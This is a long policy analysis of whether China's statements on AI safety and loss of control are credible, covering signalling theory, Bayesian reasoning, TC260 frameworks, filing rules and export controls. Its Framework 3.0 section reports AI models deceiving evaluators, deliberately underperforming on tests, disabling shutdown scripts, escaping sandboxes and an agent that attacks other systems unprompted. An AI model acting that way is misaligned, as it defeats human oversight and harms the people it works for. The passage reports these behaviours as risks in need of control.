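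A costly signal is one that a government would find burdensome to send if it weren't serious about its stated aim. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two kinds. A leader who ties his hands makes a public threat or promise and will suffer politically if he doesn't follow through. A leader who sinks costs spends something at once, for instance by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either kind, though he acknowledged that this logic fails in some real cases. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds installment costs and reducible costs, and CSET's brief *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies all four to AI.

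Xi gave no numerical target on safety, but he did promise developing countries 5,000 AI training places within five years. That promise is hard to back out of, because if China provides only 2,000, the governments he was courting can say he broke his word.

CSET lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, and China's filing process for generative AI services is an example. Beijing had to set up the process, and it accepted a delay in the public release of Chinese chatbots.

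Installment costs are those the sender must keep bearing. In Quek's example, the United States sinks costs when it builds a nuclear base abroad and pays installments when it maintains the base. Similarly, the CAC set up its filing process once but has to check each new service, and each check delays a launch.

A sender pays reducible costs up front but recovers part of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, gets more use out of them if it goes to war. State support for model testing at the Shanghai AI Laboratory is similar. CSET counts testing facilities as sunk costs, but Beijing would get more use out of them if it later made tests compulsory. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more believable even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost did so only when they were high.

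*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) explains that for a signal to be credible, sending it has to harm a dishonest sender, though an honest one may lose nothing. The filing process was expensive, but a government that cared only about political content would have paid for it just as willingly, so it is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk. Beijing's refusal to let AI companies buy Nvidia chips is similarly ambiguous. It holds Chinese developers back, but in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, attributes it to worries about American leverage.

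Yoder also argues that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. A rising state has a reason to seem cooperative while others can still hold it back, whatever it plans to do once it is stronger. China is in this position on AI because Washington can still restrict its access to chips. Chinese statements from 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how Beijing would behave if it took the lead. Patell and Guest raise the same problem about the United States, and add that a country's aims can change when its leaders do.

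### Who could punish Xi for breaking his word

Tying hands works only if somebody will punish a leader who backs down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Jessica Weeks argues that elites in many authoritarian states can impose it if they can act together, they object to backing down, and foreigners can see the threat of punishment. Many political scientists used to think that only voters could reliably do this. She argues that most authoritarian governments signal their resolve about as well as democracies do. The exceptions include personalist regimes, where the leader can keep elites from coordinating.

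China has moved towards the exception under Xi. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed him to stay on. Even a strong Politburo might not object if he neglected a promise on AI safety, because his colleagues would probably mind an economic slowdown more than a delayed warning system.

Officials below Xi have more to lose if they don't follow through. A minister can lose his post for ignoring an instruction in the five-year plan, so the NDRC's July 2026 pledge to "establish and improve" monitoring systems may be a slightly more credible signal than Xi's own call for them.

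### How far a statement should change an outsider's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what someone believed before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the government is serious, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the government is not serious.

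Suppose a serious government would give a speech about AI risk with probability 0.9, and an unserious one with probability 0.7. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. For a costly rule, such as one that keeps popular models off the market until they pass a test, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, a ratio of 8. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The last two columns show the updated probability that the government is serious, starting from 50 or 20 per cent.

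| Evidence | If serious | If unserious | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 50% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 56% | 24% |
| No speech | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 25% | 8% |
| Costly rule | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| No costly rule | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% | 14% |

The speech barely changes either person's mind, while the rule would persuade even the sceptic that the government is more likely serious than not. With these numbers, silence would lower their confidence that the government is serious by more than a speech would raise it, which helps explain why governments that are not serious also give speeches.

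When Chinese officials repeat Xi's formula, they add little evidence, because ministers quote him whatever they think. Once he has set the wording, the likelihood ratio for each further use is close to 1. Five independent speeches, by contrast, would raise a reader's estimate from 50 to 78 per cent.

Sorting governments into two types also leaves out those that are undecided. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in Framework 2.0 about loss of control in September 2025. They said it was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought. An undecided government could later take the risk seriously or lose interest, and its early statements would be honest in either case.

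### The case that the concern is real

MIRI's July 2026 memo consists almost entirely of quotations, which it presents as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment supplies more of an argument. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, holds that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided". Together, the two make a case with four premises:

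1. Senior Chinese officials have warned about AI, or called for joint rules on it, in many settings over several years.
2. Leading Chinese scientists, including some who help run CnAISDA, share the fear.
3. China has begun to invest in safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's.
4. China is in danger too, because criminals can misuse a model anywhere, wherever its developer is based.

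If all four are true, the simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders mean at least some of what they say.

A sceptic can accept the first premise and answer that Beijing risked little by issuing the warnings. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing was unenthusiastic when the Biden administration first proposed talks on AI safety, but came to support them after seeing little downside. A government that was not serious about safety would do the same. The sceptic can answer the second premise by pointing out that scientists do not decide policy. As for the third, the laboratory's tests do not stop anyone from releasing a model, and Sheehan thinks Chinese developers test for frontier risks far less than American ones do.

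The fourth premise is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on trusting anyone. Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk that Beijing may feel the danger less because it worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists, though he called the idea "half-baked". Gewirtz disagreed and said he knew of no regime more inclined to plan for catastrophe. But even a government that sees the danger may prefer to leave the work of reducing it to others.

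The official statements in the memo all come from international meetings or were addressed to foreigners. It leaves out the Third Plenum decision, the April 2025 study session and the five-year plan, which were meant for the Party's own officials and would have helped its case.

### The case that the talk is tactical

Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the May 2026 summit, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith. His argument runs as follows:

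1. Beijing's main worry about AI is falling further behind the United States, and dangerous models in private hands come a distant second.
2. Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called American chip controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development.
3. Safety talks give Beijing an opening to ask for relief, and in Geneva in 2024 its diplomats spent the meeting complaining about the controls.
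4. China distrusts arms control, which its military strategists describe as a means for great powers to protect their advantages, and it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make.

He concludes that China will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He wants Washington to tighten the chip controls and hold narrow talks on safety alone.

Others think Beijing mainly wants international standing, especially with developing countries. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, lists reasons why either government might "want to talk but do nothing". It may want to fill out a thin summit document, look like a responsible power, or delay binding rules.

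Singer and McGuire describe the Geneva talks in much the same way, but they disagree about whether 2024 is still a good guide to 2026. Singer points to China's new investment in safety and to hacking abilities that both countries now face. He also rejects any trade of chips for safety promises, so one can believe that China is concerned about safety without wanting to relax chip controls.

McGuire writes that China had "long sought" a safety dialogue, but his former colleague Gewirtz remembers Washington doing the pushing. If talks were a promising way to get chips, Beijing's early reluctance is odd, and so is its refusal to let developers buy Nvidia chips that it could have had. Both are less odd if Beijing wants independence from American suppliers more than it wants any particular chip. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports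 that the Chinese people he met asked most often for companies to be taken off American sanctions and export-control lists.

The record on broken promises partly supports McGuire. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A promise about AI would need terms that outsiders could check without having to judge intent. The 2024 nuclear statement shows that Beijing can accept a limit, though McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are the only military field where it would.

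Yoder's reasoning implies that the harder Washington presses, the less it can learn about Beijing's intentions from Chinese cooperation, since a hostile government would also cooperate under enough pressure. McGuire could accept this side effect of his remedy, because he wants Beijing to comply out of fear of detection and does not rely on its goodwill.

The tactical case explains the diplomacy better than it explains the domestic documents. A wish for chips or prestige doesn't explain why China added AI to its national emergency plan. A government can also want chips, prestige and safety at once. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that agreements are pointless. He would judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present and gives each side something new to verify.

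### Five readings of one speech

Soon after Xi's speech in July 2026, the DigiChina forum asked five specialists to interpret the speech and the conference around it. Their conclusions differ largely because they focused on different things.

Rebecca Arcesati noted that Xi had already raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. She thought his reference to "inherent" risks might show concern about flaws in the models themselves, but she was not convinced that the leadership fears misaligned AI the way researchers abroad do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had suggested a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power.

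Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, as he had at a national science conference a few days earlier. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end or mention it in passing. Lu saw a "subtle but meaningful" shift. She also offered a less flattering explanation, that China's models are nearing the frontier and its leaders need to seem responsible if they want to sell them abroad. She did not say which explanation was right.

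Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thought Xi was trying to win friends in countries without frontier developers rather than persuade Washington. Samm Sacks said officials at the conference used careful language that Chinese companies would interpret as guidance and might profit from following.

Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI despite the risks of releasing powerful models, but Kendra Schaefer still expected tighter regulation. In a longer version of her analysis, published by Sinica, she wrote that Beijing puts stability ahead of near-term gains and is willing to slow model releases.

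On Costigan's reading, the speech hardly changes the odds that Beijing is serious, because a leader courting developing countries would have said much the same either way. Lu's evidence is somewhat stronger because it is a change from past practice. Arcesati's evidence is weaker than it first appears, because AI systems that escape control were in the news by July 2026, so even an unserious leader might have mentioned them, and because the official summaries left out the sentence about them.

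If Beijing eventually restricts open models, as Schaefer predicts, that could be much better evidence of concern about safety, because Beijing would be risking the users and influence these models win China abroad. But Arcesati warned that officials might restrict them to stop Chinese technology from leaking. The form of the restriction would help to tell the two motives apart. Leakage would be the likelier reason if Beijing kept a model only from foreigners, and safety if it also held the model back at home because it failed a test for dangerous abilities.

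People who attended the conference also disagreed. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, and he expected proposals about loss of control to fail. Paul Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". Triolo's essay is mostly about China's safety institutes, whose staff have more reason than the regulators to welcome such a speech.

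### What MIRI's excerpts leave out

MIRI's memo includes three accurate quotations from Xi's speech, and its title makes clear that it collects "promising signals". Readers of the full speech will still get a different impression than the quotations give.

Xi spoke first about monitoring systems, later about a global governance framework, and only near the end about loss of control. The memo reverses this order and puts the framework straight after loss of control, so the framework looks like a response to runaway AI. In the speech, the framework appears in a passage on the UN and the needs of poorer countries, and it would cover development strategies and technical standards as well as rules.

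The memo also joins two of Xi's sentences with an ellipsis. The omitted words include a call to make oversight "precise and effective". The Chinese text, 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握, is closer to "judge more precisely how far regulation should go". A Chinese regulator could take that as a warning against regulating too much as well as too little.

MIRI quotes Xi on monitoring but stops just before he urges countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American restrictions. Fortune (2026) puts that complaint in its first sentence. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) opens with the training places for developing countries, which it calls the "concrete measures". Someone who read only one of these accounts would think Xi's main concern was runaway AI (MIRI), American restrictions (Fortune) or help for developing countries (China Daily).

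Selectively quoted statements are also weak evidence. China's government has made many statements about AI since 2017, the year from which MIRI dates its willingness to engage. Anyone could fill a page with hopeful ones whether or not the leadership was serious, so such a page has a likelihood ratio near 1. McGuire is selective too in quoting military strategists hostile to arms control, who don't speak for the leadership any more than CnAISDA's scientists do.

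MIRI did not always choose quotations that helped its argument. It quoted bland lines from the Bletchley Declaration about AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but left out the warning of catastrophic harm that China had endorsed.

### Common misreadings

A translation can suggest agreement that the Chinese text doesn't support. Xi spoke of 内生和衍生 risks, officially translated as "inherent and secondary". Kristy Loke, writing alongside Graylin and Triolo, translates these as "internal" and "external" and finds an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. But 衍生 means "derived", so it can describe anything that follows from the use of AI, including lost jobs, and does not particularly suggest attacks by outsiders.

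Readers who date an official phrase from its latest appearance can mistake repetition for a change in position. In 2026 Xi called for a global governance framework with "broad consensus" (具有广泛共识). Premier Li Qiang had used nearly the same words a year earlier, and the Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023 already contained them. MIRI lists Xi's and Li's calls as separate signals. The Chinese government also reuses whole documents. Its *Contribution by China* (2025), submitted to a UN commission that November, presents the text of the 2023 Initiative. It is more useful to compare each statement with its previous version to find what officials added or removed.

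Readers can also mistake experts' views for official ones. Five of the memo's twelve entries concern CnAISDA or individual scholars. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Ambassador Zhang Jun, who spoke for China at the same debate, did not mention extinction. Scholars like Zeng may influence the leadership, but their statements are evidence of what Chinese experts can say in public, not of what Xi believes.

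Silence is the hardest signal to interpret. It counts against a government only to the extent that a serious one would have spoken. Suppose a serious government had a 50 per cent chance of signing the Seoul statement on risk thresholds and an unserious one had a 30 per cent chance. China's failure to sign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.7, which would lower a 50 per cent belief that China is serious to about 42 per cent. Silence often has other causes. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk points out that people in China can hardly discuss terrorism or organised crime in public until the authorities have announced arrests. That alone could explain why the Chinese debate contains so little about terrorists using AI to build weapons.

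## Whether official words become rules for developers

As of December 2026, China has no rule that keeps popular models off the market until they pass a test for dangerous abilities. Such a rule would be much better evidence of concern than more speeches. Companies must complete a government filing before they open a generative AI service to the public, but no published Chinese law, regulation or standard requires them to test a frontier model for catastrophic risk before release.

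### What the filing covers

The binding rules are the generative AI measures that the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the provider has to assess its safety and file with the CAC. Officials can order a provider that skips these steps to suspend the service.

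The CAC judges the assessment largely by a standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. In the 2024 version, which CSET translated, testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of trade secrets, but none is specifically about loss of control or help with weapons. The drafters also told providers to pay attention to AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but they attached no questions or pass mark to that advice. A model can therefore pass without anyone checking whether it could help an amateur grow a pathogen.

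The measures also don't apply to a model that never reaches the Chinese public. A company could train a frontier model and use it only for its own research without filing anything. This leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a model can escape during training or testing, before any public release.

Outside testing is optional. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, and their drafters envision outside bodies and security researchers auditing open models. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

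A regulator could still privately ask a company for a test of dangerous abilities during the filing, and the company would be unwise to refuse, but outsiders might never hear of it. Publicly visible enforcement has other aims. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified during the year, mainly because of rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

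### Three versions of the safety framework

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk at greatest length in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. None of the three versions is binding, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

| | 1.0, September 2024 | 2.0, September 2025 | 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
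| Loss of control | A future possibility | The same, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of preventing it | Also a present risk, with reported incidents |
| Notable points on misuse | Weapons knowledge; automated cyberattacks | Extremists obtaining weapons knowledge; criminals retraining open models | Amateurs launching complex cyberattacks; agents attacking without orders |
| Advice to developers | General | More than 30 measures, from research to use | Guidance from research to use, with a separate framework for agents |
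| Legal force | None | None | None |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was China's first such framework to treat frontier risks in any depth, according to AI Safety in China. The drafters divided risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and those that affect society indirectly, and they put loss of control in the last group. According to Reuters, they could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. They also worried that AI could help malicious people obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

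Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 contains separate advice for research, deployment, operation and use. Under this advice, for example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies deploying the model should check outside tools for flaws.

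Framework 2.0 warns that extremists could get dangerous knowledge about weapons from models that look up documents before answering. Sheehan and Singer report that its proposed remedies include keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. This is practical advice, but it would not stop a model from finding the same material online later. The framework also offers little against criminals who retrain open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. It proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying".

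Version 2.0 also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. In Wang's view, the main objective had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. The principle made loss of control more prominent but created no duty.

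#### Version 3.0 and reported incidents

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as something that has partly begun. Its section on risks inherent in today's models describes models that acquire system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. It cites reports that some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script. Others reportedly noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, and some broke out of isolated environments into real outside systems while trying to raise their test scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can interrupt an AI system and whether safety tests work at all.

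The preface goes further, describing AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate and calling for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. In the statement of principles, the drafters say China should "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks (灾难性风险), but in the same passage they call promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). A company lawyer would read the two statements together as allowing development to proceed while promising further study.

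On cyberattacks, TC260 also describes an agent that receives a legitimate task, decides by itself to attack another system, and causes a large incident without warning. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, left this danger out of his list of risks one day earlier, writing instead about hostile forces and foreign spies. Defending against foreign hackers would not remove it, because the agent might belong to a Chinese company.

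The fifth principle of 3.0 repeats Xi's Shanghai formula almost word for word, including the soft phrase 推动构建 ("promote the building of") and the aim that AI should always stay under human control. Xi's wording therefore took at most two months to reach a document prepared under the main regulator's guidance. But the principle specifies no operator, deadline or budget for the monitoring systems, so the repetition is weak evidence that anyone has started work on them.

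#### Who the frameworks are for

Sheehan and Singer think the main audience for TC260's framework 2.0 was Chinese, because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and because the first version had led to work on Chinese standards. TC260 released 3.0 at the same annual event, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). All three versions came with an official English translation, which could suggest that TC260 also wants to impress foreigners.

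Regulators can also use a voluntary document when they supervise companies. 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprints an interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law. Wen calls 3.0 a ruler (尺子) for regulators to measure companies with, and thinks companies that follow it will also win users' trust. Both give companies a reason to read the framework carefully. However, a regulator could more easily criticise a missing activity log than a model's hidden ability to deceive.

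### Monitoring, warning and response in other documents

Officials have also put parts of the leaders' formula into a law, a technical guide and guidelines for AI agents.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it covers | Penalty for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers serving the public in mainland China | Safety assessment and filing, mainly about content | No lawful launch; suspension |
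| Emergency response guide, September 2025 | Nobody | Classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, in force 2026 | The state | Risk monitoring and assessment; safety supervision | None |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Developers of AI agents, as guidance | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | None reported |

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the formula's strongest legal basis because it commits the state to strengthening the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. But it places no duty on developers, and AI Safety in China notes that the provision doesn't directly address specific risks such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

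The article could still give the CAC the legal grounds it needs to create new duties. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes the new article as a legislative basis for future rules on AI. If so, the CAC could cite it when requiring developers to test for frontier risks. A company might object that a sentence about what the state will do is weak support for a duty on private developers, but Chinese companies rarely challenge their regulators in this way.

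A TC260 practice guide of 22 September 2025 sets out how to classify AI security incidents by type and severity and how to respond to each. It is the closest China has come to publicly defining an AI emergency, but it doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. It would help a company more with a chatbot that had leaked customer data than with an agent that had copied itself to servers abroad.

TC260 has since set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The report identifies 11 threats, most of them everyday problems such as data leaks, tool misuse, and failures that spread between systems. It recommends limiting agents' autonomy and giving people ways to intervene. These measures would also help against loss of control, whether or not the drafters intended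 that.

The agent guidelines that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 are closer to an instruction. Reuters reports that developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines are at level 3 on the commitment scale. A requirement to "improve" doesn't set how quickly a developer must be able to stop an agent, or how often a stop may fail.

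Officials have moved faster on ordinary failures. In July 2026, the South China Morning Post article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark to evaluate AI models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A government benchmark could later include questions about pathogens or deception, and the testers would by then have experience evaluating models.

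The CAC's warnings about loss of control and biological risk, which AI Safety in China reported in September 2026, are by themselves only level 1 statements. They deserve more weight than the same warnings from a diplomat because the CAC could ask about both dangers in its filing process. It had not announced such a change by early December.

### An AI law without a draft

China's legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft of a general AI law has appeared. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into such a law. In Chinese lawmaking, research can mean anything from collecting foreign examples to finishing a text, so Sun's remark gives little indication of when a law might come.

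Scholars have also written drafts of an AI law. One group, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for the developers of foundation models (large models on which others build products), and licences for high-risk AI activities. Licensing would give the government a clear point at which to require tests. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* lists another group's proposal. The legislature has enacted neither. According to AI Safety in China, experts were still revising their drafts in 2025 and publishing more in October 2026.

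These drafts show what Chinese lawyers consider possible and would save officials time, but they are poor predictors of what the government will adopt. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that academics were still debating AI governance intensely while officials had become much more cautious, and that many of the debates seemed to have little influence on policy.

The newest official plans are more promising. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others from early November, describes a wide set of safety standards in preparation, partly in response to fears that AI could escape human control. A planned law would cover data, computing power and algorithms, and regulate important uses of AI. The reports give no timetable. If the standards apply from development onwards and regulators enforce them, they could close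 the gap in the 2023 measures, which don't cover models that companies only use internally.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one stated aim was to prevent misuse. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

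Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the draft followed months of private meetings, beginning in June, between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and other companies about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The ministry stopped well short of the strictest option. It exempted technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offered simplified licensing for open-source exports. AI Safety in China described the result as "not the end of open weight".

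The draft has two large gaps as a safety measure. It doesn't restrict what developers may release within China, so a model too dangerous to export could still be sold there. It also restricts open models the least, although they are the easiest for foreign criminals to misuse, since criminals can download them and remove their safeguards. The controls seem designed more to keep valuable technology from competitors than to prevent a catastrophe. The licensing process could still become useful, because officials will have to decide which models are sensitive and will have a reason to ask what those models can do.

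Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may regulate open models in tiers (分级管理), presumably leaving most of them alone and restricting the riskiest. The effect on safety would depend almost entirely on whether officials based the tiers on dangerous capabilities, which somebody would have to test for.

### Standards first, law later?

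Defenders of China's approach can reply that the lack of a binding rule matters less than it seems, because China regulates by standards first and law later. On this account, experts identify the risks in a framework, TC260 turns the framework into standards, regulators make companies follow them, and the legislature passes a law once officials know what works. Sheehan and Singer give this argument some support, since they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States has done with its own voluntary guidance.

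For generative AI, China issued the binding rules first, then standards on how to comply with them. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The CAC published draft rules in April 2023 and final rules in July, which took effect on 15 August. TC260 published detailed requirements in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. The order given in the reply is right only in putting a general AI law last, since China still doesn't have one.

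The standards on labelling AI-generated content also filled in the details of an existing duty, since regulators had already required labels in their 2022 rules on synthetic media. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of the labelling standards in that plan had taken effect by October.

Both cases suggest that a standard changes companies' behavior when a binding rule backs it. Chatbots are already subject to such a rule. Without new legislation, TC260 could expand its generative AI standard to include tests for pathogen design, hacking and resistance to shutdown, and the CAC could reject models that did badly on them. The defenders' reply is therefore reasonable for models that companies offer to the Chinese public, but much weaker for models they use only internally.

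Officials first wanted the generative AI rules to require that all training data comply with the government's information controls. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that would have set Chinese companies back by months, and the requirement never took effect in that form. Companies could make the same objection to a safety test that delayed every new frontier model, and add that American rivals face no such test.

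Timing is the biggest problem for the reply. The CAC drafted binding rules on chatbots less than five months after ChatGPT's release, but loss of control has been in the framework for 27 months without leading to a required test. Part of the reason is probably that political content worries the Party more. Another is that listing forbidden topics is easier than deciding what score makes a model too dangerous. Sheehan and Singer noted in October 2025 that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere. That was a fair reason for delay in 2024, but it has become less convincing as developers and institutes have gained experience with such tests.

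TC260's planned standard for grading AI risks will be a good test of whether official words become rules for developers. The committee began looking for organisations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which proposed grading systems by their intelligence, use and scale of use. If the standard ties the top grade to measured abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and the CAC makes the grade part of its filing process, Chinese developers will have to test for catastrophic risk without any new law. A standard that graded systems only by industry and number of users would not add that requirement. The first binding duty will more likely come through the filing process than through an AI law, because the CAC already runs that process and the legislature hasn't published a draft law.

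## What counts as an AI safety institute in China

If the CAC ever requires developers to test for catastrophic risk, somebody will have to design and run the tests. Britain and the United States have government institutes that do this kind of work. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is instead a network of eight existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some members test models, but the network itself mostly represents China abroad.

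### Mandate, resources and access

The loose definition of an AI safety institute used so far could cover both a well-funded testing laboratory and a few professors who meet twice a year. Three criteria help distinguish them: whether a government has given the body a task, whether it has its own staff and money, and whether it can examine AI models.

Access needs careful interpretation in China because many of the best Chinese models are open, and any university team can test them without asking permission. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so access is most valuable before then, while the developer can still fix a problem or hold the model back.

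The British institute passes all three tests. According to Singer and colleagues, it started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests whether models can, for example, help a novice launch a cyberattack. The American institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tests models. According to the Asia Society, its mandate is weaker because it shares the work with several other agencies. A presidential order of June 2026 began to set up classified testing of models' cyber abilities, but developers take part voluntarily.

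Canada and France built their AI safety institutes as networks, as China later did. The Canadian government gave its institute C$50 million over five years and had it draw on existing research organisations. France's INESIA coordinates existing public bodies from inside the government. A network can therefore have a clear mandate and, as in Canada, its own funding.

### From worried scientists to rival bids

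Some Chinese scientists were worried about catastrophic risks from AI by the late 2010s. In ethical norms published in 2021, a committee advising the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The committee's chair was Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics signed an international statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

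Chinese scientists and officials were at Bletchley when Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and by mid-2024 prominent Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Several welcomed the idea at a conference in Beijing in June. A month later, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network of foreign ones, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Many observers took the Third Plenum's clause on AI safety, published the same month, as a hint that China would create one.

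Several groups then put themselves forward. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (the Yi Zeng who warned the UN Security Council about extinction) had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" during a speech at the UN. He also came to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened that month. A similarly named group had started in Shanghai in July, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

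The Chinese name of the network that emerged translates literally to the name on Zeng's slide. But DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) pointed out that the network includes neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group. Singer and colleagues think the government liked a network because it didn't have to choose one institution over the others. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer attended the Paris summit, suggested that no institution had emerged as the leader and that Beijing had not decided what it wanted. Both explanations could be true, and neither suggests that the leadership was in a hurry to have models tested.

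China also had a diplomatic reason to set up an institute. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member and had no institute to represent it. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or whether Chinese officials had been slow or had feared that a new institute would be turned away.

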